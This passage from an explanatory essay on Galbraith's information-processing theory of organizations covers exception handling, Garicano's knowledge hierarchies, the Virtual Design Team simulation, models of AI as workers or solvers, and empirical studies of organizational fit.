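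A clinic could do this by persuading patients to come at quieter times. Suppose that between 20 and 60 patients arrive each day, with an average of 40. If the clinic has enough doctors for 60, a third of their time is idle on average. If lower fees on quiet days narrow the range to between 35 and 45, the clinic needs doctors for only 45, and about 11% of their time is idle. This change doesn't fit any of the four remedies, because the clinic has less slack than before and its departments and information systems are the same.

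Another counterexample is the questionnaire one clinic sent to new patients. In his 1968 paper, Galbraith presented it as a way to reduce uncertainty, as an alternative to both slack and better coordination. He also suggested that a clinic could accept only patients referred by another doctor, which would turn away the cases it knows least about. Although one could call the questionnaire an information system, it does not send anything up to an overloaded manager during the work.

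These cases contradict the claim that an organization must adopt one of the four remedies. The four may still cover the ways to change an organization's structure and standards once its managers have done what they can about the uncertainty itself. This narrower claim is useful to a designer, but whether it holds depends on how broadly one reads the categories. For instance, hiring a second manager fits only if extra managers count as part of a vertical information system.

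### Slack by default

Galbraith also claimed that if managers don't deliberately adopt a remedy, the organization ends up with unplanned slack. Its performance falls until the information its work requires matches what it can process, so work comes in late, over budget or below standard.

The overload example makes this plausible. As the backlog grows, some workers wait for answers and finish late, while others guess and are sometimes wrong. The manager could also handle all 20 exceptions a day by spending 24 minutes on each instead of 30, but her decisions might be worse.

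They might also be just as good. She may have been spending longer than necessary on each case, or she may now stay two hours late every evening without any customer noticing a difference. A defender of the claim could reply that her late evenings are slack, since slack includes extra time. If she works faster instead, the defender could say that the organization had more capacity than anyone realized, or that the task was less uncertain than it looked. If the defender can freely redefine slack, capacity and uncertainty after the event, no result could count against the claim. It would be true by definition, like the proposition that an organization must obtain the information it lacks or perform worse.

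Researchers can test the claim if they first define its terms. They would need a measure of uncertainty that does not depend on results, a list of what counts as each remedy, and standards for cost, delivery time and quality. The claim would then be false if an organization's uncertainty rose and it still met all three standards without adopting any of the remedies.

A study that Galbraith was running with Donald Marquis at MIT came fairly close to this. It covered 32 research and development projects for NASA and the Department of Defense, all of them technically demanding. The outcome was whether a project overran its cost and schedule. Three of the variables corresponded to remedies:

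- A project that used PERT had a stronger information system than one that relied on simple progress charts.
- A project organization, in which staff worked for the project's manager, was more self-contained than one in which they stayed in specialized departments.
- A contract awarded without competition was likely to contain more slack, because the contractor could put generous estimates in it.

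The study also recorded whether a project depended heavily on subcontractors, which makes coordination harder.

Galbraith predicted that overruns would be most likely where specialized departments and heavy subcontracting were used without PERT. The early results were in that direction, but their *t*-value, which compares the size of an estimated effect with its margin of error, was 2.04, just short of the 2.07 or so needed to meet the usual 5% standard in a sample this small. Competitive bidding and the lack of PERT each appeared to increase overruns, but their *t*-values were only 1.02 and 1.47, so these results could easily be due to chance. The clearest result, with a *t*-value of 2.50, was that among projects with their own staff and many subcontractors, those without PERT did best. Galbraith had not expected this and could find no obvious explanation.

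Even clearer results would have left the default claim partly untested. The outcome measure did not include hardware quality, and a team can meet its budget and deadline by delivering worse hardware. This omission matters because Marquis and David Straight had found that specialized departments produced technically better work than project organizations did. The study also had no measure of lateral relations, so a project without the other three remedies might have been relying on engineers who called each other. Finally, the claim is about difficult projects with no PERT, no staff of their own and no slack in their contracts. Testing it required another term in the analysis, which Galbraith left out because some of the combinations might not have occurred among only 32 projects.

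## How has exception handling been modelled?

Galbraith's claim about slack by default was hard to test because he defined its terms loosely. A mathematical model or computer program needs precise definitions, including what counts as an exception, who decides it and how long that takes. The economist Luis Garicano used a few equations to model who in a firm should know what. Engineers at Stanford University wrote a program that simulates a design project exception by exception. More recently, economists have added AI to Garicano's equations, either as a worker that asks for help or as an expert that gives it.

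### Garicano's hierarchy of knowledge

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, Garicano (2000) treated work as a stream of problems, some common and some rare. Learning to solve any of them takes resources, and answering someone else's question takes time away from other work.

Suppose a repair shop gets ten kinds of fault. The most common makes up 30% of jobs, and the others make up 20%, 14%, 10%, 8%, 6%, 5%, 4%, 2% and 1%. Each worker takes one job a day and produces nothing that day if he can't fix the fault. Learning to fix each kind of fault costs 7% of a worker's full daily output, perhaps because skilled people demand higher pay.

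A worker on his own should learn every fault that occurs in more than 7% of jobs. There are five such faults, and knowing them lets him handle 82% of jobs. Learning them uses up 35% of a full day's output, which leaves him with 47%. In the general model, he keeps learning until *f*(*z*) = *c*, where *f*(*z*) is the frequency of the rarest problem he learns and *c* is the cost of learning it.

The shop can do better by dividing up the knowledge. The workers learn only the two most common faults and pass the other half of their jobs to a manager, who has learned the remaining eight kinds and needs a quarter of a day to answer each question. Eight workers together ask her four questions a day on average, which fills her time, and the team completes all eight jobs. Learning takes up 14% of a day's output for each worker and 56% for the manager, or 1.68 days' output in total. That leaves 6.32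 days' output for nine people, about 70% each instead of 47%. With these numbers, no other split between workers and one level of managers does better.

The gain from referring problems to a manager comes from using rare knowledge more often. A worker who meets a fault in 1% of jobs, or one day in a hundred, sees it too rarely for it to be worth learning to fix. The manager sees it eight times as often because eight workers refer it to her.

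Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, use a swap to explain why workers should learn the common problems. If the manager knew the most common fault and the workers knew the second and third most common instead, everyone would still learn the same number of faults, and the team could still fix all of them. But the workers would pass 66% of their jobs to the manager instead of 50%, so the manager could help only six workers. Whenever someone higher up knows a more common problem than the people below, swapping the two saves time without requiring anyone to learn more problems.

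A hierarchy is useful in this model only because people can't tell in advance who knows the answer. When a worker fails to fix a fault, he learns only that he doesn't know how. If he knew which specialist could fix it, he could go straight to that person. Since he doesn't, the most efficient approach is to ask someone who knows a little more, who can ask someone else in turn. Each request takes up the helper's time but not the worker's, even when the helper doesn't know the answer either.

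In the model, every fault also takes the same effort to learn, so rarity and difficulty become much the same thing. This removes Perrow's distinction between the number of exceptions and how hard they are to analyse. In a real shop, a worker might reasonably learn a rare fault that takes five minutes to explain and leave a common one that takes a year.

### How many workers can one manager help?

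The size of the manager's team follows from her time:

*workers per manager = 1 / (time per question × share of problems passed up)*

The time per question is the time a manager spends on one question, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on one problem. If a problem takes a worker a day and a question takes the manager a quarter of a day, the time per question is 0.25. The share passed up is the proportion of problems that workers can't solve. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg write the same relationship as a limit on the manager's time, 1 ≥ *hn*(1 − *F*(*z*)), where *h* is the time per question, *n* is the number of workers and *F*(*z*) is the share of problems the workers can solve. If the manager uses all her time, the two sides are equal and rearranging them gives the formula above.

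At 0.25, she can help 1 / (0.25 × 0.20) = 20 workers if they pass up 20% of their problems, but only 10 if they pass up 40%.

The formula also reproduces the limit in the earlier overload example, where each of 40 workers did ten tasks in an eight-hour day. Each task took 48 minutes, so a 30-minute exception takes 0.625 of a task's time. With an exception rate of 4%, the formula gives 1 / (0.625 × 0.04) = 40 workers. But with 40 workers, the manager's queue grows without limit. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *The Turing Valley*, acknowledge that such models leave out queueing and idle time by treating questions as a smooth flow.

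A real manager therefore needs a smaller team than the formula allows. With 20 workers who each pass 20% of their jobs up to her, she would have no spare time. With 16 workers, she would be busy 80% of the time, and by the queueing formula an answer would take 1.25 days on average. With 10 workers, it would take half a day.

In Garicano's model, firms can have more than one level of managers, each smaller than the one below. If 1,000 workers each face one problem per period and pass up half of them, and each question takes a quarter of a manager's period, the firm needs 125 managers. If those managers can solve all but 10% of the original problems, the next level needs 25 people to handle the rest.

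### Cheaper knowledge and cheaper communication

A worker's autonomy in this model is the share of problems he settles without asking. A searchable manual or a good training program increases autonomy, because it makes knowledge easier to acquire and so makes it worthwhile for workers to learn more. A telephone reduces autonomy. When asking is easier, it is better for workers to learn less and ask more. The table shows the best arrangement for the repair shop under each change.

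| | Faults each worker learns | Jobs passed up | Workers per manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original shop** | 2 | 50% | 8 |
| **Learning costs half as much** | 3 | 36% | 11.1 |
| **A question takes 0.15 of a day instead of 0.25** | 1 | 70% | 9.5 |

Both technologies let a manager help more people, so a wider span of control alone does not show whether workers have gained or lost autonomy.

Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen tested these predictions in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014). They used data on manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries, including how much workers and plant managers could decide for themselves and how many people reported to each plant manager. Plant managers had more autonomy and more people reporting to them in firms with enterprise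 resource planning, software that gives them up-to-date figures on stock, orders and production. Production workers had more autonomy where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both groups had less autonomy in firms with internal data networks, which make it easier to consult people elsewhere in the firm.

A firm that already trusts its plant managers might be more inclined to buy them better software. The researchers therefore also used differences in adoption that came from factors outside the firms' control, such as distance from the birthplace of the leading planning software and national differences in telecommunications prices, and found the same pattern. This is good evidence that the two technologies work differently, though a planning system mostly supplies facts about current stock and orders, while the workers in Garicano's model lack knowledge of how to solve a problem.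 The result also complicates Galbraith's picture of vertical information systems, which carried facts up to a manager who decided, because in these firms better information went with more decisions being made lower down.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's survey describes two other findings that fit the model. In American law firms, more knowledgeable lawyers led larger teams, as we would expect if firms want to spread scarce expertise over many cases. In France, the effect of a firm's growth on wages depended on whether the firm added a level of management. In the model, people with another level of experts to ask can know less, so the firm can pay them less for their knowledge. However, wages measure knowledge only indirectly, and neither finding comes from observing which problems people passed up the hierarchy.

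### The Virtual Design Team

Raymond Levitt's research group at Stanford began work on the Virtual Design Team in 1988. The program was meant to let managers test an organization's design on a computer before putting it into practice, as engineers do with bridges. Jin, Levitt and colleagues (1994), in *The "Virtual Design Team"*, started from Galbraith's 1977 book and wrote his account of exceptions into the simulation step by step.

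The user first describes a project as a network of activities, such as the piping design for a refinery, and gives each one a size, a complexity and an uncertainty. The user also lists the people or subteams who will do the work, their skills and who supervises them. The program then runs as follows:

1. **Work.** Each subteam takes tasks and messages from its in-tray. Its speed depends on how well its skills match the activity.
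2. **Checking.** When a subteam finishes a piece of work, the program decides at random whether the work passes its check. Failure is more likely if the activity is complex or the subteam is poorly suited to it.
3. **Referral.** A failure produces an exception. The project's policy on centralization determines whether it usually goes to a subteam's own manager or to someone higher, such as the design manager.
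4. **Attention.** The exception joins the other items in that manager's in-tray. Half the time, the manager picks the item with the highest priority. The manager picks by waiting time weighted by priority in 20% of cases, takes whatever lies on top in another 20%, and chooses at random in the remaining 10%.
5. **Decision.** The manager tells the subteam to redo the work, patch it or ignore the failure.
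6. **Default.** If no answer comes within a set time, the subteam ignores the failure and goes on to the next task. Jin and colleagues call this "delegation by default".

Waiting therefore delays the subteam and, if the answer takes too long, leaves a fault in the design. The program records the delay as a longer project and the faults as the share of exceptions that nobody corrected. When a manager in the simulation is overloaded, work is late at first and then gets worse, much as Galbraith said of organizations that adopt no remedy. This result can't count as evidence for his view, because the programmers wrote the default rule themselves.

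Choosing who receives exceptions involves a trade-off. Jin and colleagues assumed that senior managers have a wider view of the project and are more likely to order faulty work redone. But senior managers also take longer to answer, so centralization should improve the design but lengthen the schedule.

Other parts of the program represent Galbraith's lateral relations. People exchange more messages when their activities are uncertain, and the user schedules meetings for them in advance. They may skip messages or meetings, which saves time but lowers the project's score for coordination. The program also includes irrelevant messages, which take time to read.

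### How well did it predict real projects?

The group modelled three industrial projects, running each scenario three to five times and averaging the results. For the design of an oil refinery, they compared a team that had voice mail with one that did not. In one comparison, voice mail shortened the simulated work by about 4%, from 182 working days to 174. The difference was much larger than the variation between runs, and it was in the direction the researchers expected from Galbraith's theory.

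Jin and colleagues compared the simulation with an experienced project manager's judgement, using the engineering of a subsea oil module off Norway. When they moved decisions about exceptions from lower managers to higher ones, the simulated project took 4% longer, while the project manager had expected an increase of 17%. They considered the simulated increase acceptable because it was of the right order of magnitude, and said they had not yet calibrated the program's numerical predictions.

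For someone planning a project of 500 working days, a fourfold gap is the difference between a delay of 20 days and one of 85. The 17% was also only the manager's forecast, and nobody ran the same project twice to measure the effect of centralization. The two comparisons show that the program behaves as Galbraith's theory predicts and as an experienced manager would expect. They are much weaker evidence about how real projects respond, particularly since the researchers based the in-tray percentages on what they called limited field observations.

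### Why later versions added conflicting goals

The first two versions covered complex but routine design work by people who all had the same goals. Levitt, Thomsen and colleagues (1999), in *Simulating Project Work Processes and Organizations*, removed both restrictions in a third version. Its activities could be flexible, with more than one acceptable way to carry them out, and its participants could have different goals.

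The two changes belong together. If a pipe has to follow one standard route, it hardly matters that one engineer cares most about cost and another about safety. If several routes are workable, the engineers may prefer different ones, and they may still disagree after exchanging every relevant fact. Daft and Lengel made a similar point about ambiguous problems.

*The Virtual Team Alliance (VTA)* (Thomsen, Levitt and Nass, 2005) extended Galbraith's framework further to include this. Besides raising exceptions, people in its simulation can look for alternatives, clarify goals, and monitor subordinates or delegate to them selectively. They can also engage in "steamrolling" and "politicking". An exception can therefore be a symptom of a quarrel that a manager might be unable to resolve even with more time and better reports.

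Levitt and colleagues used the third version of the program to model two main subsystems of a satellite launch vehicle. They described the case as initial evidence that the program could predict where an organization would break down and help managers compare ways to prevent the breakdown. One case can show that such a prediction is possible, but not how often the program would wrongly predict a breakdown.

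### Two different managers

Managers are useful in Garicano's model because they know how to solve more problems than their workers, and in Galbraith's because they can see more of the interdependent work. The repair shop and job shop examples show how much this difference matters.

If everyone in the repair shop learned all ten faults, nobody would need the manager. Training would not have helped Galbraith's dispatcher, who knew how to dispatch but didn't know that a rush order was coming from the next department. A live display of every department's orders would have solved that problem, but it would not help a repairer facing a fault he has never seen.

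The repairer can take his question to anyone who can fix the fault, including an expert in another building who has no authority over him, but the dispatcher has to take his conflict to somebody who can see both departments and tell them which job goes first. Garicano's model has no such conflicts, because solving one problem has no effect on the next. It also leaves out referrals made only to get permission.

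The Virtual Design Team model comes closer to Galbraith's view. Its activities depend on one another, a failure in one can disrupt others, and its senior managers make better decisions because they have a wider view. It also includes the waiting that Garicano left out. But the user has to supply dozens of numbers, while Garicano's span formula takes only two.

Both models optimistically assume that workers at the bottom of the organization never get something wrong and pass it on as finished. Garicano's workers always know when they have failed to solve a problem, and every exception in the Virtual Design Team begins with a check that detects a failure.

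### AI as a layer in the hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI to a version of Garicano's model in which people differ in how much they know, and so in the share of problems they can solve. The less knowledgeable become workers, and the more knowledgeable become "solvers" who answer the workers' questions. AI turns computing power into any number of extra agents, all with the same knowledge. A firm can use autonomous AI as a worker or a solver, but AI that is not autonomous can only give advice.

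In one of their illustrations, an AI can solve 42.5% of problems alone, and answering a question takes half as long as doing a job. Each AI worker passes the other 57.5% of its problems to a person, so by the span formula one person can support about 3.5 AI workers. If that person can solve 90% of problems, each AI worker completes 90% of its jobs with her help. The firm rents each AI worker for 0.425 of a job's value, which is what the AI would earn on its own. That leaves 0.475 per AI worker, or about 1.65 in all, compared with the 0.9 she would produce working alone.

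A "basic" AI has the knowledge of people who were workers before it arrived, and it pushes some of them into answering questions. The best solvers switch to helping the AI, so the remaining workers get help from less knowledgeable colleagues and complete fewer jobs. An "advanced" AI, with the knowledge of former solvers, answers questions at low cost, and some human solvers go back to routine work.

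The most knowledgeable people gain from autonomous AI in either case. The least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough, and anyone who knows exactly as much as the AI loses, because a rented agent can replace them perfectly. When AI can only advise, the least knowledgeable do best, since they get cheap help without having to compete with the AI for work. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI, because some computing power goes unused.

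Several assumptions drive these results:

- **Computing power is plentiful relative to human time.** There is always more AI than people can supervise, so competition keeps its price down to what it could earn alone.
- **The AI knows less than the most knowledgeable person.** If it knew as much, the people at the top would lose.
- **Help is cheap enough for everyone to work in a two-level firm before AI arrives.** Otherwise, the most knowledgeable can lose too.
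- **Work never runs out.** In an extension where computing power exceeds the work available, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed.

Ide and Talamàs also limit firms to two levels, although they report that many of their findings extend to more.

No firm in the model uses AI at both levels, because an AI solver would know the answers to exactly the same problems as the AI worker asking it. Similarly, if an AI agent delegated to a copy of itself and the copy lacked the knowledge to answer a question, sending the question back up would be pointless. It could still help if the delegating agent had seen more of the task, which is Galbraith's reason for referral, but the model leaves this out.

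### When the handler knows different things

A single scale of knowledge fits AI poorly, since a system can be better than people at one part of a problem and worse at another. Ide and Talamàs's later model in *The Turing Valley* has two dimensions of knowledge, with the AI ahead in one and people ahead in the other. The AI tries each problem first and passes its failures to a person, who spends as long on each as on a new problem. This arrangement would be useless under the old assumptions, but in this model it helps if the person is more likely to solve a problem the AI has failed to solve than one picked at random.

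Suppose a person and an AI face 100 problems. Both can solve 20, only the person can solve another 20, only the AI can solve 40, and neither can solve the remaining 20. The person would solve 40% of problems picked at random. The AI passes up the 40 it can't solve, and she solves 20 of them, or 50%. Her success rate is higher because the AI has removed 40 problems she couldn't have solved and only 20 she could.

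If the AI improves where it is weak, the effect on her depends on which problems it learns to solve. If it learns to solve 4 problems that only she could solve and 8 that neither could, 28 problems still reach her and she solves 16, or 57%. Her time becomes more valuable and, in the model, her wages rise, even though fewer problems require her help. If the AI instead learns to solve 8 that only she could solve and 2 that neither could, she solves 12 of the 30 that reach her, or 40%, and her wages fall.

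The result changes if she can build on the AI's partial work. They may then be able to solve problems together that neither could solve alone. If they can combine their knowledge perfectly, she would have helped to solve every problem the AI newly learns in its weak area, and her wages always fall.

In this model, a good handler needs to know different things from the person who asks, but not necessarily more. Likewise, Simon's accountant would have done better to take a difficult entry to the finance department than to his own boss.

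### When the AI doesn't know it has failed

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, assume that some of an AI's answers are wrong but look right, which makes upward referral harder than it would be if the AI always recognized its own failures. If AI takes over the easier tasks in their model, human workers must check every AI answer and redo the bad ones. Workers can judge only answers within their own knowledge, so the firm has to employ people who know at least as much as the AI.

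Let *r* be the share of tasks the AI does and *e* its error rate. Checking an answer takes a fraction *v* of the time needed to do the task by hand, and fixing a bad one takes a further fraction *q*. The workers' time per task is then:

*worker time = (1 − r) + r(v + eq)*

In one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations, *v* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.8. With an error rate of 10%, their formulas give the following results.

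| Share of tasks AI does | Worker time per task | Problems a worker can solve | Expert time per task | Workers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 41% | 0.30 | 3.4 |
| 40% | 0.79 | 51% | 0.24 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 0.58 | 80% | 0.10 | 5.8 |

The firm hires fewer workers, but they know more. The number of workers per expert falls slightly at first, because AI saves more of the workers' time than the experts'. It then rises as better-trained workers ask fewer questions. Xu and colleagues find the same fall and rise when AI assists workers, answers their questions or helps the experts. In these three cases, however, the firm can hire less knowledgeable workers.

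They conclude that cutting senior staff early could create bottlenecks in exception handling and quality control, because the need for senior experts may hold steady or grow in the early and middle stages of adoption. This conclusion depends on the assumptions that workers catch every error they are trained to catch and that experts can solve every problem. If tired workers missed some errors, the table would understate the real cost.

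*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) gives more support for flatter firms, but only under a strong condition. It finds that AI reduces the best number of levels, or leaves it unchanged, if a firm with more levels than the best all-human firm can always remove a level of managers without raising its costs. That condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. The model also has no upward referral, so it can't show what would happen to the exceptions that the removed managers used to decide.

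Xu and colleagues connect their model to two studies of employment. In one, early-career employment fell by about 13% after 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment held steady or rose. In the other, firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9–10% within six quarters, mainly by hiring less. A firm might do this because it wants fewer and more knowledgeable workers to check AI output, or simply because it has less routine work to give to beginners. The employment figures alone don't show which reason applies.

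## Does research on real organizations support the theory?

Models and simulations show what follows from Galbraith's assumptions, but not whether the assumptions hold in actual clinics, factories and agencies. The theory makes three claims about real organizations, and any of them could be false even if the others were true:

- As tasks become more uncertain, people coordinate less through rules and plans and more through personal contact.
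- Uncertain tasks overload the hierarchy with exceptions.
- Organizations perform better when their capacity to process information matches the amount their work requires.

Researchers have often tested the claim about coordination and have mostly confirmed it. Their results on performance are mixed, and they have studied overload directly much less often.

### The Boeing case

Galbraith's case study of Boeing, a 1968 working paper published in a collection in 1970, compares the company with its own past. His theory implies that an organization that gives up one remedy must adopt another, as Boeing did when it replaced spare time with more detailed scheduling.

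A comparison within one company avoids the differences between industries that weaken the three-firm comparison. But Boeing was building the 747, a far larger airliner than its earlier ones, and might have wanted better scheduling for that reason alone. The theory also grew out of Galbraith's work at Boeing, so the case can illustrate the theory but doesn't test it independently. The case also doesn't show how well Boeing would have performed under another design.

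### From rules to personal contact

Studies of many units can show whether the pattern is general. Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974), in *A Task Contingent Model Of Work-Unit Structure*, examined 120 work units in a government employment-security agency, the kind of office that finds people jobs and pays unemployment benefits. They classified the units by how difficult and varied their tasks were, and described three basic structures, which they called the systematized, service and group modes.

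In 1976 Van de Ven, Delbecq and Richard Koenig published a study of 197 units in such an agency. They distinguished three ways of coordinating work: impersonal rules and plans, personal contact between individuals, and group meetings. According to Daft and Lengel, units whose work was less routine or more interdependent relied less on rules and more on personal exchanges and meetings. Daft and Lengel also cite four other sets of studies in which units with more varied tasks processed more information.

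These results support the claim about coordination, but they don't show that the units chose their methods to suit their work. Van de Ven and Drazin (1984), in *The Concept of Fit in Contingency Theory*, point out that a head office often prescribes different structures for different kinds of unit. An agency might give its claims clerks a thick manual and require its job counsellors to meet every week. A survey would then find the pattern Galbraith predicted, even if the counsellors thought the meetings useless.

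Rules can also support contact between people, so the pattern shouldn't be taken to mean that contact simply replaces rules. *Coordinating Mechanisms in Care Provider Groups* (2002) tested this in patient care by examining routines, team meetings and boundary spanners (people who link one group with another). All three affected performance through what the study calls relational coordination, which depends on frequent communication and good working relationships. Organization design theory had led researchers to expect routines to replace such interaction, but the routines worked by improving it. For instance, a standard recovery plan might specify when a nurse should call the physiotherapist and give them a common starting point for the call. This finding is less of a problem for Galbraith than for a theory of pure substitution, since he expected organizations to keep their rules when they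 added other ways to coordinate.

### Did more exceptions go up the hierarchy?

If Galbraith is right, employees should refer more problems to their managers as work becomes less predictable, until the organization adopts a remedy that reduces these referrals. A survey taken after that might find no more referrals in units with uncertain work than in units with routine work.

The 1976 study of the employment agency found that people in units with more uncertain tasks used horizontal contact and group meetings in place of both rules and the hierarchy. Van de Ven and Drazin describe a related model in which the best-performing units give supervisors less discretion, and employees more, as task uncertainty rises. It also predicts that people in such units will settle conflicts by confronting them openly instead of relying on authority.

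However, a supervisor can be busy even when only a small share of exceptions reaches her. Suppose staff in a routine unit have 10 exceptions a week, take 8 to their supervisor and settle 2 between themselves. Staff in a less predictable unit have 40, take 8 to their supervisor and settle the other 32. Staff in both units consult their supervisors equally often, although they take 80% of exceptions to the supervisor in the first unit and 20% in the second. If the second supervisor's cases are also harder, she may be overloaded while the first is not.

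Uncertainty does not always lead to more decentralized communication. Michael Tushman's 1979 study compared about 21 high-performing research and development projects with 20 low-performing ones in a large corporation. Van de Ven and Drazin report that communication was more centralized where the environment was more changeable, the opposite of what Tushman had predicted. The relationship was stronger in the high-performing projects. Perhaps a few well-connected people were best placed to follow outside events and tell everyone else. But they may only have passed on information, so this finding is not direct evidence that exceptions went up to them for a decision.

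To test overload directly, researchers would record each exception, who decided it and how long the answer took. They would follow the same managers as uncertainty rose to see whether delays lengthened before the organization changed its structure. The published accounts of these studies report no such figures, so researchers can't tell whether a clerk called a colleague because the supervisor was too busy or because the colleague was the obvious person to ask.

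### What counts as a good fit?

Tushman and Nadler (1978) made the claim about performance more precise in *Information Processing as an Integrating Concept in Organizational Design*, which used uncertainty and information processing to bring together several strands of research on structure. They argued that an organization's tasks, its environment and the dependence of its units on each other determine how much information it needs to process, while its structure determines how much it can process. With too little capacity, decisions are late or poorly informed, and with too much, people spend time on unnecessary reports and meetings. Tushman and Nadler expected several structures to work in the same situation, so a test of the theory has to allow for more than one good design.

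"Fit" is the usual name for this match, and Van de Ven and Drazin showed that researchers used the word in three ways.

Some researchers took a **selection** approach, assuming that surviving organizations must already fit their circumstances. They looked only for a correlation between task and structure, so their results could not show whether one structure performed better than another. Van de Ven and Drazin put many early studies in this group, including the 1974 study of the employment agency.

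**Interaction.** Other researchers asked whether a structure had different effects on performance in different circumstances. If a weekly meeting raises output by 10% in units with unpredictable work and lowers it by 5% in routine units, meetings and task uncertainty interact. A common statistical test uses the equation

*performance = a + bN + cC + d(N × C)*

where *N* is the information needed and *C* is the capacity to process it. If *d* is positive, more capacity helps most where the need is greatest.

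**Systems.** A third group treated an organization's features as a single pattern. In this approach, a unit with unpredictable work may need expert staff, frequent meetings and wide discretion all together, and having only one may do little good.

### Tests that measured performance

Van de Ven and Drazin reviewed three direct tests for interaction: Lawrence Mohr's study of health departments, Johannes Pennings's study of a brokerage firm, and Tushman's study of research projects. Linda Argote later tested the idea in hospital emergency units. She compared programmed coordination, such as rules and schedules, with non-programmed coordination, in which staff work things out as they go.

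Keller (1994), in *Technology Information-Processing Fit and the Performance of R-and-D Project Groups*, studied the question in research and development. Premkumar, Ramamurthy and Saunders (2005), in *Information processing view of organizations*, applied Galbraith's theory to relationships between companies in a supply chain.

| Study | Sample | What had to match | Result for performance |
|---|---|---|---|
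| Mohr, 1971 | 144 units in 13 local health departments | Routineness of work and style of supervision | No support |
| Pennings, 1975 | 40 branches of a brokerage firm | Uncertainty and participation, power and communication | No significant interactions |
| Tushman, 1979 | About 41 research and development projects | Task, environment and interdependence with patterns of communication | Partial support |
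| Argote, 1982 | 30 hospital emergency units | Uncertainty about incoming patients and type of coordination | Support |
| Keller, 1994 | 98 research and development groups | Two features of the task and information processing | Support for one feature |
| Premkumar and colleagues, 2005 | 142 purchased products | Information needs and capability | Support |

Mohr expected autocratic supervision to suit routine work and democratic supervision to suit nonroutine work. Instead, the style of supervision had a clearly larger effect on its own than in combination with the type of work. If one style is better in most units, a health department gains little from matching its supervisors to their tasks. Pennings's result is also a problem for the theory. He measured uncertainty and several features of structure, and found that their combinations made little difference to morale, anxiety or production.

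Tushman's best evidence for the theory was that high-performing projects with more complex tasks communicated more than those with simpler tasks, while low-performing projects showed no such difference. But his results on interdependence were not statistically significant, and his result on changing environments was the opposite of what he had predicted.

Argote's results support Galbraith more clearly. Programmed coordination contributed more to a unit's effectiveness when uncertainty about patients was low, and non-programmed coordination contributed more when it was high. Emergency units do similar work in similar buildings, so they are easier to compare than a plastics firm and a container firm. However, Strack, Kolbe and Boos (2011) note that two-way divisions of coordination like Argote's often mix up separate attributes. A daily staff meeting, for example, is scheduled in advance but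 relies on conversation.

Keller's design is also stronger because it followed the groups over time. Managers rated each project's quality at the time and again a year later. Groups received better ratings both times when their information processing matched how nonroutine their work was. The later ratings make it less likely that good results produced the match, although a manager's long-standing opinion of a group could affect both ratings.

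In Keller's results, a match between information processing and how hard the work was to analyse did not predict project quality. Of Perrow's two dimensions, only the one closer to the number of exceptions mattered. One explanation is that information helps a group deal with many unfamiliar cases but can't supply the judgement a puzzling case needs. Another is that Keller's measures did not capture the kind of communication that would have helped.

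Other studies suggest that the source of information matters as well as the amount. *Coordination and Output Attainment in Work Units Performing Non-routine Tasks* (1985) examined academic research units in Austria, Belgium, Hungary and Poland. The effect of coordination on a unit's output depended on where the unit got its information. Galbraith's capacity measure is compatible with this finding, but a researcher who only counts meetings or messages would miss it.

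### Why fit is hard to measure

Keller measured misfit as the absolute difference between a group's need for information processing and how much it has. On a scale from 1 to 7, a group that needs 6 and has 4 has a misfit of 2, as does a group that needs 2 and has 4. The measure counts these as equally harmful, though the first group may make decisions without enough facts while the second wastes time in meetings. Keller also had to assume that the two scales match, so that a task scored 6 calls for information processing scored 6.

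Galbraith's theory is also hard to test because an organization that lowers its standards needs less information. Suppose a department misses its deadlines so often that it stops trying to meet them. Its staff now need less information about each other's work, so a researcher who arrives later may find a good fit between the department's information needs and its capacity, even though it performs poorly. To avoid this problem, researchers would have to hold every organization to the same standard or measure each one's needs before it adjusts its targets.

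Another approach is to estimate what structure usually goes with each kind of task and see whether units that depart from it do worse. Robert Dewar and James Werbel did this in a study of credit reporting agencies. Van de Ven and Drazin report that Dewar and Werbel compared deviations in three features of structure with two outcomes, staff satisfaction and conflict, and that only one of the six relationships was significant. If the theory were false and the six tests were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level.

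Dewar and Werbel based their line on all the departments in their sample, including any that were badly organized, so it reflects the average structure, which may not be the best one. Diane Ferry instead based her line on high-performing units and then tested it on a separate sample with a range of performance, so she didn't judge units by a standard that their own results had helped to set. But her test shows only that units do better when they resemble successful ones. This could be because they process information well or because they share some other advantage, such as experienced staff.

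Van de Ven and Drazin thought testing one feature at a time was a mistake. In their invented example, eight units each have six features that may or may not suit their work. The four high performers each have four suitable features, and the four low performers each have two. The number of suitable features separates the two groups perfectly, yet four of the six features show no relationship with performance when tested separately, because the unsuitable features differ from unit to unit.

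They therefore proposed measuring a unit's distance from an ideal pattern:

*distance = √(sum of squared differences from the ideal on each feature)*

If the ideal unit scores 5 for staff expertise and 2 for standardization, and a real unit scores 4 on both, the distance between them is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2. In a preliminary test with 230 observations, Van de Ven and Drazin found no significant interactions for 11 separate features, but units farther from the ideal pattern tended to perform worse. The correlation was −0.25, so distance accounted for about 6% of the variation in performance. This is evidence that the pattern matters, though most of the variation has other causes.

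The available samples could also explain weak results. If organizations with a very poor fit close or reorganize, a survey includes few of them, and the remaining differences may be too small to detect. Huber (1986), in *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval*, says that most studies of organization design had small samples and a restricted range, and that studies at a single point in time were widespread. He was writing a research proposal, so he had a reason to stress the faults of earlier work, but Van de Ven and Drazin describe the restricted range in similar terms.

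### When people disagree about the question

Even a perfect measure of missing information would leave out ambiguous cases. Daft and Lengel distinguish these from uncertain cases, in which people know which variable matters but not its value. In an ambiguous case, people don't know which variables belong in the problem.

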